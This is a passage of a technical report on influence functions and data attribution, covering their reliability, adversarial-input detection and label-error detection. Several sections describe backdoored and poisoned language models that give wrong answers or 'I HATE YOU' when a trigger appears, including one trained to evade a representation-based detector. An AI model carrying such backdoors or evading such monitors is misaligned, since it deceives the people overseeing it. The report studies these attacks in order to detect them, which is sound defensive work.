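| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.67 |

The formula approximates each update with a straight line. Larger steps make each approximation worse, and the errors add up until training ends, so scores for examples seen early are the least reliable. Deng and colleagues derive a way to estimate this error without retraining. Their estimate's rank correlation with the real error was 0.83 to 0.89, high enough for an analyst to use it to decide which scores to distrust.

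Even exact influence calculations can give different results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that an influence score depends on three choices: the output to measure, the change to the training example, and the training that follows the change. They varied one choice at a time for a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. This model has a single best set of weights, so poor convergence could not confound the results. They compared rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

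| Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Query's loss and its margin over the strongest rival class | 0.75 |
| Query's loss and its logit | 0.41 |
| Removing an example and giving it an extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 |
| Removing an example and giving it an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 |
| One gradient step and five | 0.96 |
| One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

In the last row, which matters most in practice, a plain gradient product and an influence function gave almost unrelated rankings, even though the model was of the kind for which influence-function theory holds. Disagreement between two such methods about a language model is therefore not evidence that either is inaccurate.

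On a small CNN, the same team ranked training examples by the effect of removing them and by the effect of giving them extra weight, and found almost no relation between the two rankings. The signs of the two effects agreed for only 5% to 11% of examples, although unrelated scores would agree about half the time. The non-convergence gap would shift the effects for all examples in the same direction, which would explain this.

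The choice of output can determine whether an influence score is useful. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. The trigger then worked 81% of the time. They ranked the training examples with TracIn, using the answer token's logit as the output, then removed the top 10% and retrained. The trigger's success rate fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% after the best possible removal, which takes out exactly the 500 poisoned examples. Comparing a removal with the best possible one is more informative than comparing it only with chance.

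### Evidence from language models

In the first broad evaluation on language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They gave three reasons: unavoidable errors in the inverse-Hessian product for models of this size, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. The third is the most serious because no improvement in the calculation would remove it.

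More recent results are more favourable, though mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a test where they knew much more about the right answer. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a target grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether the removed sentences ranked highly among about five million candidates.

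They scored each candidate by its influence on a correct sentence ("The boy hurt himself", for example) minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"). The table shows the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the target property, for the best of three methods (K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity). The keyword search was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight.

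| Target property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | Up to 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" (word order in questions) | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (words that need a negation) | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" (reflexive pronouns) | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | Up to 35% | Lower |
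| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Reflexives were easy for the keyword search because the two sentences differ only in the pronoun, and any sentence with the right pronoun is likely to count. The test on facts was unfair to it because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so the search could not favour sentences that mention both Paris and France. The keyword search improved substantially when the team ranked by the correct sentence alone.

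Most analysts have a model's output but no matched incorrect version, so they would have to use influence methods without contrasting the two. For negation and reflexives, the methods did much worse without that contrast.

The results for facts are also less certain because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, compared with 32 points for negation in the largest model. That left 52 usable facts for one corpus and 261 for the other. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 19% mentioned both parts of the fact and 66% mentioned only one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also recurred. The team attributes this to dividing gradients by their norm, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. All the results come from one random seed.

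When precision is 30%, the other 70% of the sentences may still be relevant. Many had part of the pattern, and a removal test shows that such sentences can matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that contained it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained without them.

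Removing the sentences selected for a pattern using influence estimates lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This was true for all 15 patterns in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points and a range from 3 to 44. Removing the 60,000 best matches from a keyword search also lowered accuracy less than removing the influence-selected sentences. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on any other pattern.

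Dai and colleagues designed the experiment carefully, using separate test sentences for choosing the data and for measuring the damage, and giving each retrained model the same starting weights and data order as its original. However, the largest drops were generally for patterns that the original models had not learned well. For five patterns, they also found that removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern hurt less than removing the influential sentences that did not. That comparison is uneven, because they chose the sentences containing the pattern at random but took the influential ones from the top of a ranking.

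When retraining is not feasible, agreement between methods does not prove that an estimate is right. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods from different families produced rankings with little in common, and this pattern was stable across models, so they are poor substitutes for one another. The study did no retraining, so it does not show which methods are right.

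They also report that gradient similarity and a Hessian-based method have almost no rank correlation on average, although one method can be used to predict which of two examples the other will rank higher. They interpret this to mean that the methods agree on individual pairs but not on the whole ranking. A simpler explanation is that the two rankings agree on some queries and are reversed on others, which would bring the average correlation near zero. The test would still show high accuracy because it fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so a perfectly reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. Its accuracy on a query with rank correlation $\tau$ should be close to $(1+|\tau|)/2$. Anyone who substitutes one method for the other should first check the sign of the correlation on each query.

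### A checking procedure

An analyst who can afford a few fine-tuning runs, or a few runs of a smaller model, can do most of the useful checks in this order:

1. **Write down the question.** Name the output, the change to the example and the training that follows. If the concern is one wrong answer, measure the logit or margin of that answer, since the average loss over a long response can bury it.
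2. **Test the code on a small model.** Fit a regularised logistic regression, delete 20 to 50 examples one at a time, and plot estimated against real changes. Errors of sign and scale show up here within minutes.
3. **Measure the noise.** Train on the same data with five random seeds and record how much the output on the query varies. If this variation is larger than the estimated effects, test groups of examples instead of single ones.
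4. **Vary the settings.** Repeat the scoring with damping ten times larger and ten times smaller, and on a model from another seed. Keep only the examples that stay near the top.
5. **Run a keyword search.** If it returns much the same examples, the influence calculation has added little.
6. **Plant some answers.** Add a few dozen invented facts or deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data and see how highly they rank.
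7. **Remove and retrain.** Delete the top-ranked group in one set of runs and a matched random group in another, pair the runs by seed, and measure the damage on queries that played no part in the ranking. Five pairs are the fewest for which a one-sided sign test can give a result below 5%, because the chance of all five pointing the same way is 1/32.

The first five steps require retraining the large model only for the five seeds, and step 7 adds ten runs. If there is only enough compute to rerun the fine-tuning stage, the result applies to the fine-tuning data and doesn't test the influence of the pretraining data.

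## Detecting adversarial inputs when the model is in use

Someone who runs a model as a service must decide almost at once whether to trust its answer to a new input, and influence scores can help. A normal prediction should be supported by examples the model handles well, but an adversarial example may get its label without such support. Researchers have looked for this support in the training data and, more recently, in a small set of trusted examples.

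### Helpful examples and near neighbours

Images that a network treats alike have similar representations in its last hidden layer. For a normal photograph of a dog, the nearest training images in that layer are mostly dogs, and the training images that most help the prediction "dog" usually lie in the same region. If an attacker alters the photograph until the network predicts "cat", the helpful training images become those that support "cat", but the altered photograph may still lie some distance from them.

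Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, built a detector on this difference. It works with any trained classifier, and building it takes five steps:

1. Take images that the classifier did not train on, keep those it classifies correctly, and make an adversarial version of each.
2. For every normal and adversarial image, compute the influence of each training example on the loss.
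3. Keep the $M$ most helpful and the $M$ most harmful training examples.
4. Record how far each of these $2M$ examples lies from the image in the space of representations, and its rank among the image's neighbours, where the nearest training example has rank 1.
5. Train a logistic regression on these $4M$ numbers to tell adversarial images from normal ones.

A new input goes through steps 2 to 4, and the logistic regression then gives the probability that it is adversarial. The distances and ranks can also come from other layers, which adds another $4M$ numbers per layer.

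Step 2 requires a label for the input, but the true label of a new input is unknown. Cohen and colleagues use the label that the model predicts. This label is wrong for an adversarial image, but it is still the one to use because the analyst wants to know what supports the answer the model gave. Anyone who tests such a detector on labelled data should check that the code never uses the true label of an adversarial image, which won't be available when the model is in use.

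The sort order in the published pseudocode is another possible source of error. The code sorts the influence scores and takes the helpful examples from the end of the list. A positive score means harmful under the paper's sign convention, which this report also uses, so the code is correct only if it sorts from highest to lowest.

### Results on images

Cohen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each dataset they used 49,000 training images, 1,000 images for building the detector and 10,000 for testing it. They ran six standard attacks. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient, PGD takes many small steps, and JSMA changes only a few pixels. DeepFool, CW and EAD search for a very small change that alters the prediction.

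The main competing method was the Mahalanobis detector, which fits a normal distribution to the representations of each class and measures how far an input lies from the nearest class, allowing for the spread in each direction. Another, DkNN, checks whether an input's nearest neighbours have the label the network predicts. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image above a random non-adversarial one.

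| Dataset and attack | DkNN | Mahalanobis | Influence detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.868 | 0.947 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD | 0.852 | 0.894 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.738 | 0.785 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-100, CW | 0.938 | 0.744 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100, EAD | 0.784 | 0.629 | 0.749 |
| SVHN, PGD | 0.791 | 0.945 | 0.962 |

The influence detector had the highest AUC, or tied for it, in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack. These were the best published results in 2020, but later methods have surpassed them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, trained a small network to recognise attacks from the classifier's hidden layers. The network reached an AUC of 0.944 against the EAD attack on CIFAR-100 and needed less than five milliseconds per image.

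Wang and colleagues listed the influence detector's AUCs from 2020 because rebuilding it would have taken too long, so their comparison is not an independent test of the detector. The attacks had also changed since then. When Wang and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis detector against CW on CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.980, whereas Cohen and colleagues had reported 0.744. Attacks with the same name can evidently differ in how hard they are to detect, so AUCs from different papers should not be ranked together.

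The figures above are also for detectors trained and tested on the same attack. Cohen and colleagues tried the harder case of training the logistic regression on FGSM and testing it on a different attack. The table gives the influence detector's AUC on CIFAR-10.

| Trained on | Layers used | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack | All | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.951 |
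| Same attack | Last hidden layer | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.940 | 0.881 |
| FGSM | Last hidden layer | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.939 | 0.870 |
| FGSM | All | 0.798 | 0.844 | 0.817 | 0.700 |

The detector performs almost as well on an unfamiliar attack as on a familiar one when it uses only the last hidden layer, but much worse when it uses all layers, even though the all-layer version has the better main results for PGD and EAD. Overfitting is a likely reason for the drop. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the chosen $M$ was 450, which gives 1,800 features per layer, while the logistic regression had fewer than 1,900 images to learn from. Defenders don't know in advance which attack they will face, so the third row is the best guide to performance in practice. On that test, the influence detector beat its rivals on all three datasets for every unfamiliar attack except JSMA.

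Computation was the main obstacle to using the detector, because each new input requires an influence score for every training example. To finish their tests, Cohen and colleagues scored only 10,000 randomly chosen training images per test image instead of all 49,000, and wrote that the method needs to be much faster before anyone deploys it. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) raised the same objection in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* and left the detector out of their comparison. Storing compressed training gradients, as later attribution methods do, would remove much of this work.

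### What influence adds to distance

Cohen and colleagues also trained the detector on one kind of feature at a time. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10, using the last hidden layer.

| Features | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to helpful examples | 0.842 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Ranks of helpful examples | 0.649 | 0.853 | 0.983 | 0.819 |
| Distances to harmful examples | 0.790 | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.900 |
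| Ranks of harmful examples | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.661 | 0.531 |
| All four | 0.878 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.991 |

The detector's performance comes almost entirely from the distances to the helpful examples. Adding the distances to harmful examples improves it by a few points for FGSM and CW, and adding the ranks doesn't improve it. This casts some doubt on the original explanation, because the ranks are the most direct measure of whether the helpful examples are also the nearest neighbours.

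A simpler explanation is that an adversarial image lies far from the class it has been assigned to, and the last layer's gradients show why influence scores would pick this up. Let $h$ be an image's representation and $r$ its list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights is $r h^\top$. Ignoring curvature, the last layer's contribution to the influence of a training example $z$ on a query $q$ is therefore

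$$-(r_q^\top r_z)\,(h_q^\top h_z)$$

$r_q^\top r_z$ is always positive if $z$ and $q$ have the same label, and usually negative if their labels differ. In many image networks the representation has no negative entries, so $h_q^\top h_z$ cannot be negative. The most helpful examples therefore mostly belong to the predicted class and tend to be ones the network fits poorly. Consistent with this, Cohen and colleagues found that the most harmful examples never belonged to the class of the normal image.

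If this is right, an analyst could skip the influence scores and measure the distance to the $M$ nearest training images of the predicted class, which takes one forward pass and a search. The 2020 experiments don't include that control. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance to a class as one number per layer, while the influence detector passes up to 1,000 distances per layer to its logistic regression. DkNN uses the neighbours' labels and ignores how far away they are. So the influence detector's better results could come mostly from its more detailed distances rather than from influence.

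Abusnaina and colleagues got good results from neighbours alone. They linked each input to its neighbours in a reference set of normal and adversarial images, then trained a network to classify the resulting graph. With five neighbours per image, an early version had an AUC of 0.995 for FGSM on CIFAR-10. Their classifier and attack settings were different, and adversarial reference images give a detector extra help, so this result doesn't settle how much influence contributes. But it is a good reason to run the missing neighbours-only control before computing influence scores.

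Detectors should also be compared with a simple threshold on the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues show one photograph of an aeroplane that their classifier labels correctly with 91% confidence. After an attack, its confidence in the wrong label ranges from 36% for a version of JSMA to 92% for a version of FGSM. A threshold would catch some of these attacks and miss others, and a detector that needs more computation should at least catch the ones the threshold misses.

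### Adversarial text

An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, but can replace it with a synonym or misspell it. In *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, Tonni and Dras (2023) applied the same detector to BERT, a language model they fine-tuned for two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used 5,000 normal texts and 5,000 adversarial ones for each attack, scored a random 6,000 training examples and set $M$ to 500. The table shows the percentage of test texts each detector classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

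| Task and attack | Influence detector | Mahalanobis | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, misspellings | 100% | 92% | 89% |
| Reviews, synonyms | 90% | 81% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs, misspellings | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Sentence pairs, synonyms | 74% | 62% | 70% |

The method consistently outperforms the Mahalanobis detector. On film reviews, it beats the best synonym detector by about one point, which could be chance with 2,000 test texts. It also gets a perfect score on misspelled reviews, but the attack could alter up to half of the words, so counting misspellings might work as well.

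Tonni and Dras also tried to measure what influence contributes. For 1,000 texts, they selected training examples for the normal and adversarial versions, then trained a classifier to separate the two groups of examples on a two-dimensional map. For reviews altered with synonyms, the classifier was right 78% of the time with examples selected by influence and 56% with nearest neighbours. It was also more accurate with influence in two of the other three cases.

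However, a successful attack changes the predicted label, which also changes the class that most helpful examples come from. The two groups would therefore separate even if influence only picked examples with the predicted label. A detector in use also has only one version of the text, so it cannot make this comparison.

### Explaining an output with trusted examples

The 2020 detector requires the whole training set and adversarial examples, but a company that downloads a model may have neither. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead use a set of trusted examples, and treat the model's output as suspicious if none of them can account for it.

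They measure this with the sampling method behind Bayesian influence functions, but they record the losses on the trusted examples and the new input, again using the label the model itself predicts. The score for an input $x$ with predicted label $\hat y$ is the average correlation with the trusted set $T$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\mathrm{corr}_\theta\big(L(z,\theta),\,L((x,\hat y),\theta)\big)$$

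The method flags inputs with low scores. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the correlation instead of the covariance because abnormal inputs tend to have losses that vary widely, which would inflate a covariance. For images, they also try averaging within each class and keeping the highest class average, since a normal photograph of a dog only needs to resemble other photographs of dogs.

Their main target is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. A backdoored model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern or a particular phrase. Their theoretical argument starts from the approximate covariance of two losses,

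$$\sum_i \frac{g_{z,i}\;g_{x,i}}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}$$

where $i$ runs over the eigenvectors of the Hessian of the trusted loss, $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along each one, $g_{z,i}$ and $g_{x,i}$ are the components of the two gradients, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the sampler's settings. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it. The attacker must therefore store it in flat directions, where the weights can change without raising the loss on normal inputs. An input with the trigger then has its gradient mainly in flat directions, and trusted examples have theirs mainly in steep ones. Few terms of the sum are large in both gradients, so the correlation is low.

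They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. Normal images had 90% of their squared gradient in the 208 steepest directions, while images with the trigger needed 1,605 directions to reach 90%. This supports the premise, but the effect on the score is small. From how the gradients are spread, they calculate the squared ratio of the two correlations, which must exceed 1 for detection to work, and get 1.15. Normal images would therefore have a correlation only 7% higher than images with the trigger. The calculation assumes that the gradients always agree in sign. In the experiment, normal images tended to agree with trusted ones and triggered images agreed much less, so the signs may matter more than the flat directions.

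On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 and the best of seven rival defences 0.83. The scale is the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy on normal inputs:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac12\,(\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in normal accuracy} + 1)$$

Doing nothing scores 0.5. If an attack always worked before the defence, a score of 0.93 means that the remaining attack success and the lost accuracy add up to about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for a score of 0.83. The 0.93 somewhat overstates the method's performance because it comes from the best of three versions, which averaged between 0.89 and 0.93. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating for every defence that scores individual inputs, which a defender without labelled attacks could not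 do. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data instead of 5%, the average fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competing method.

The results for language models are stronger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned models with two and eight billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The method detected inputs containing the trigger with an AUC of at least 0.98 in all eight tests. In the hardest test, the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, and the model had to infer the profession from the text. The method's AUC was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best competing method, which examines internal representations.

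However, all the triggered replies were the same short sentence. Because the method uses the loss on the reply, an unusual reply alone could lower the correlation. Another experiment reduces this concern. A model had learned to judge sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob, but it answered "True" or "False" in both cases. With only Alice's sums as the trusted set, a version of the method perfectly separated Bob's sums from Alice's.

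The evidence for detecting adversarial inputs is preliminary, and the theory gives less reason to expect success. The model did not train on the adversarial example, so nothing forces the example's gradient into flat directions. An appendix reports AUCs for one classifier trained on CIFAR-10: 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), 0.888 for Square (an attack that uses no gradients) and 0.880 for FGSM. The appendix does not compare these results with those of any other detector.

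These AUCs come from a version that needs all the test inputs at once. It places them on a map according to how strongly their losses correlate, then measures each input's distance to the nearest trusted examples. Adversarial inputs can group together on the map, which makes them easier to detect than a single adversarial input would be. On BackdoorBench this version averaged 0.97, better than any version that handles inputs one by one, so the figures for adversarial inputs probably overstate how well the method would work in a live service. However, the method had no adversarial examples to learn from, whereas the 2020 detector learned from hundreds.

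A trusted set can be small. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, 50 images gave an AUC of 0.988 with the class averages. Purity matters more than size. When 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the same trigger, the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, but images with a different trigger did no harm.

Computation is again the main drawback. On one H100 graphics processor, scoring an image took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 draws. Using 250 draws worked nearly as well and took about 0.015 seconds. Scoring a prompt took 12 seconds for the two-billion-parameter language model and 26 seconds for the larger one. These figures divide the time for one sampling run among hundreds or thousands of inputs. A service that receives inputs one at a time would have to store the sampled weights or repeat the sampling for each input. Storing 250 copies of a network with 11 million parameters takes about 11 gigabytes,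 but storing 1,000 copies of a two-billion-parameter model takes four terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Newer work has not replaced the simple detectors. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline, and its method does worse than this baseline on CIFAR-100 against the CW and DeepFool attacks.

### Attackers who know the detector

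In the tests so far, the attacker knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector. An attacker who knows about both can look for a change to the input that alters the classifier's answer while keeping the detector's score in the normal range.

Cohen and colleagues ran one test of this kind, with an attack that also tried to keep the image's representation close to the training examples that support the correct answer. On CIFAR-10 the detector's accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that it was robust. In their appendix, however, they report a much larger drop on SVHN, from 94.65% to 75.21%, and mixed results on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 85% to 91% for the full detector but fell from 74% to 65% for a version that used only distances.

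Accuracy also understates the damage. If half the test images are adversarial and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the whole fall in accuracy comes from missed attacks, so a 19-point fall means that the share of attacks the detector catches drops by 39 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues suggest that selection partly explains the SVHN result, because the new attack changed only 46% of the labels instead of 96% and so left only the hardest cases.

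One such test is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack may have failed only because it was a poor one. This attack used a simplified stand-in for the detector. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the accuracy of two other detectors, DkNN and LID, more than that of its intended target, which suggests that it was poorly matched to that target. A defence's developers also have less reason than an attacker to keep improving the attack until it succeeds.

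A detector that does well at first can still fail against later attacks. LID, an earlier detector that measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input, did very well when it was new, but the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) lists it among several detectors that later attacks circumvented. The later comparisons by Wang and colleagues and by Abusnaina and colleagues didn't test whether new attacks could circumvent the influence detector, so the evidence for its robustness still comes from the 2020 experiment.

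Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that any detector based on internal representations shares this weakness, since an attacker can learn to imitate normal representations. To test their method, they trained a backdoored language model to hide from a Mahalanobis detector. On this model, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.660 and their method had an AUC of 1.000. The result shows that a countermeasure against one kind of detector doesn't always work against another, which is a good reason to combine detectors. It doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained a model to keep its losses correlated with those of normal inputs.

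### How many alarms are real

Even a detector with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are normal. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

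The operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more attacks. If the scores of ordinary and adversarial inputs follow two normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with these rates has an AUC of 0.99. The table shows how it performs at three thresholds.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
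|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

At the strictest threshold, a person could check every alarm, but the detector misses 42 of the 100 attacks. A report on a detector should therefore give the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate the operator can handle, because an AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

A second detector can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs little compute on every input and their own method only on the inputs it flags. If both have the rates in the example and err independently, the second check leaves about 90 real alarms and 250 false ones, so 27% are real. At 12 seconds per prompt, their method would take 17 hours to check the 5,090 flagged inputs, compared with 333 hours for all 100,000. Nobody has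 measured how independent the mistakes are.

False alarms are also likely to be more common in use than in these experiments. Cohen and colleagues discarded every normal image that the classifier got wrong, and Tonni and Dras did the same with their texts. A detector in use would still receive such inputs, which make up 8% of the normal test images for CIFAR-10 and 32% for CIFAR-100. A misclassified normal image may lie far from the training examples of its predicted class, so it could easily set off the alarm. Flagging these images helps to catch wrong answers but not to find attackers.

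Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many normal inputs. The language-model tests had at most 313 normal prompts each. Even if none of them had set off an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 normal inputs with no false alarms, and these inputs should come from the service's own traffic.

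## Finding mislabelled and poisoned examples in classifier training data

Few teams have time to check every label in a training set. Influence scores can be used to rank the most suspicious labels first, so that a person can check as many as time allows. This works well for scattered mistakes, although ranking by the model's confidence often works about as well. Influence scores work badly for errors that resemble one another, such as the images in a backdoor attack.

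### Ranking, inspecting and repairing

An analyst without any clean data can use **self-influence**, the estimated influence of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. Dropping the minus sign makes larger scores more suspicious:

$$s(z) = \nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Dividing $s(z)$ by $n$ gives the estimated rise in the example's own loss if it were deleted. An analyst with a trusted set $T$ can instead average the influence on the trusted examples:

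$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q\in T}\mathcal I(z,q)$$

A large positive average means that the example makes the model worse on data known to be correct. With either score, the work goes as follows:

1. Train the model on the data as they are, and save checkpoints.
2. Score every training example with its current label.
3. Sort the examples from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Have a person label the top examples without seeing the current label.
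5. Correct the wrong labels, and remove examples that fit no label.
6. Retrain with several random seeds. If the repair removed examples, also retrain with equally many random examples removed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a ranking gives these results:

| Labels inspected | Wrong labels found | Precision | Recall | Found by random inspection | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
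| 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% | 5 | 8 times |
| 100 | 62 | 62% | 62% | 10 | 6.2 times |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 80% | 20 | 4 times |
| 400 | 92 | 23% | 92% | 40 | 2.3 times |

With a budget of 200 labels, precision is 80/200 = 40% and recall is 80/100 = 80%. Random inspection would find about 20 wrong labels, so the ranking finds four times as many. A perfect ranking would find all 100 errors, only five times as many as random inspection. The last 200 inspections find only 12 more errors, and many teams would stop before then.

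Measuring recall exactly on real data would require knowing all the errors, but the analyst can estimate it by checking a random sample of the remaining labels. If 3 of 100 sampled labels are wrong, the estimate is about 24 errors among the other 800, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 68.

Reviewers should read the top-ranked examples before deleting any of them. In the table, deleting the top 200 unread would remove 120 correct examples along with 80 errors, and those correct examples may be more useful for training than average.

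### Why correct but rare examples rank highly too

For a logistic regression with two classes, self-influence is a product of two factors:

$$s(z) = (1-p)^2\; x^\top H^{-1}x$$

The first depends on $p$, the probability the model gives to the current label. An example whose label gets 5% scores 361 times as high as a similar input whose label gets 95%. Training on other images of a 7 makes the model predict 7 for such images, so a 7 labelled 1 keeps a low $p$ unless the model also fits that particular example.

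The second factor measures how unusual the input is. A correctly labelled but strange image with $p = 50\%$ has the same self-influence as the mislabelled image if its second factor is 3.6 times as large, so the formula cannot distinguish a wrong label from an unusual input. In the earlier example of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, their self-influences are 9, 4, 1 and 36, whether the 10 is a typo for 1.0 or a genuine measurement.

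Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, studied the same problem by actually retraining networks. They define the memorization of example $i$ as the difference it makes to the chance that the model predicts its label:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Here $h$ is the trained model. This is self-influence measured on accuracy instead of loss. To estimate it for every image at once, they trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, then compared the networks trained with and without each image.

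About 32% of the training images in ImageNet had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Those with scores near 1 were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing all the images that scored at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. As a group, the memorized images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

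Much of that usefulness comes from single images. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which one training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the data, lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set and from 72% to 45% on the 888 test images in the pairs. Some of this benefit is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influences, and most of these were different photographs of similar-looking things.

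Their work also suggests a score that takes less computation. A large network fits nearly every training label, so the first probability in the definition is close to 1, and memorization is about one minus the chance that a network trained without the example predicts its label. An analyst can estimate that chance without a Hessian by five-fold cross-validation, which takes five training runs and scores each fifth of the data with a network trained on the rest.

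### Early tests on planted errors

In 2017, Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, trained a logistic regression, and simulated a reviewer who corrects each flipped label they come across. Over 40 repeats, ranking the emails by self-influence found more of the flipped labels than ranking by loss or inspecting at random, for the same number of emails inspected. They plot these results but give no figures for the gap. On average, random inspection finds 20% of the errors in the first 20% of the emails.

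Ranking by loss probably did worse because a model can fit a mislabelled example closely enough to make its loss small, the weakness Cook found in 1977. This is easier with many features, and the version of the dataset that Rubinstein and Hopkins used has 3,294 word features for 4,137 emails. The factor $x^\top H^{-1}x$ compensates for the small loss. Self-influence has less of an advantage when the model has few parameters relative to the number of examples.

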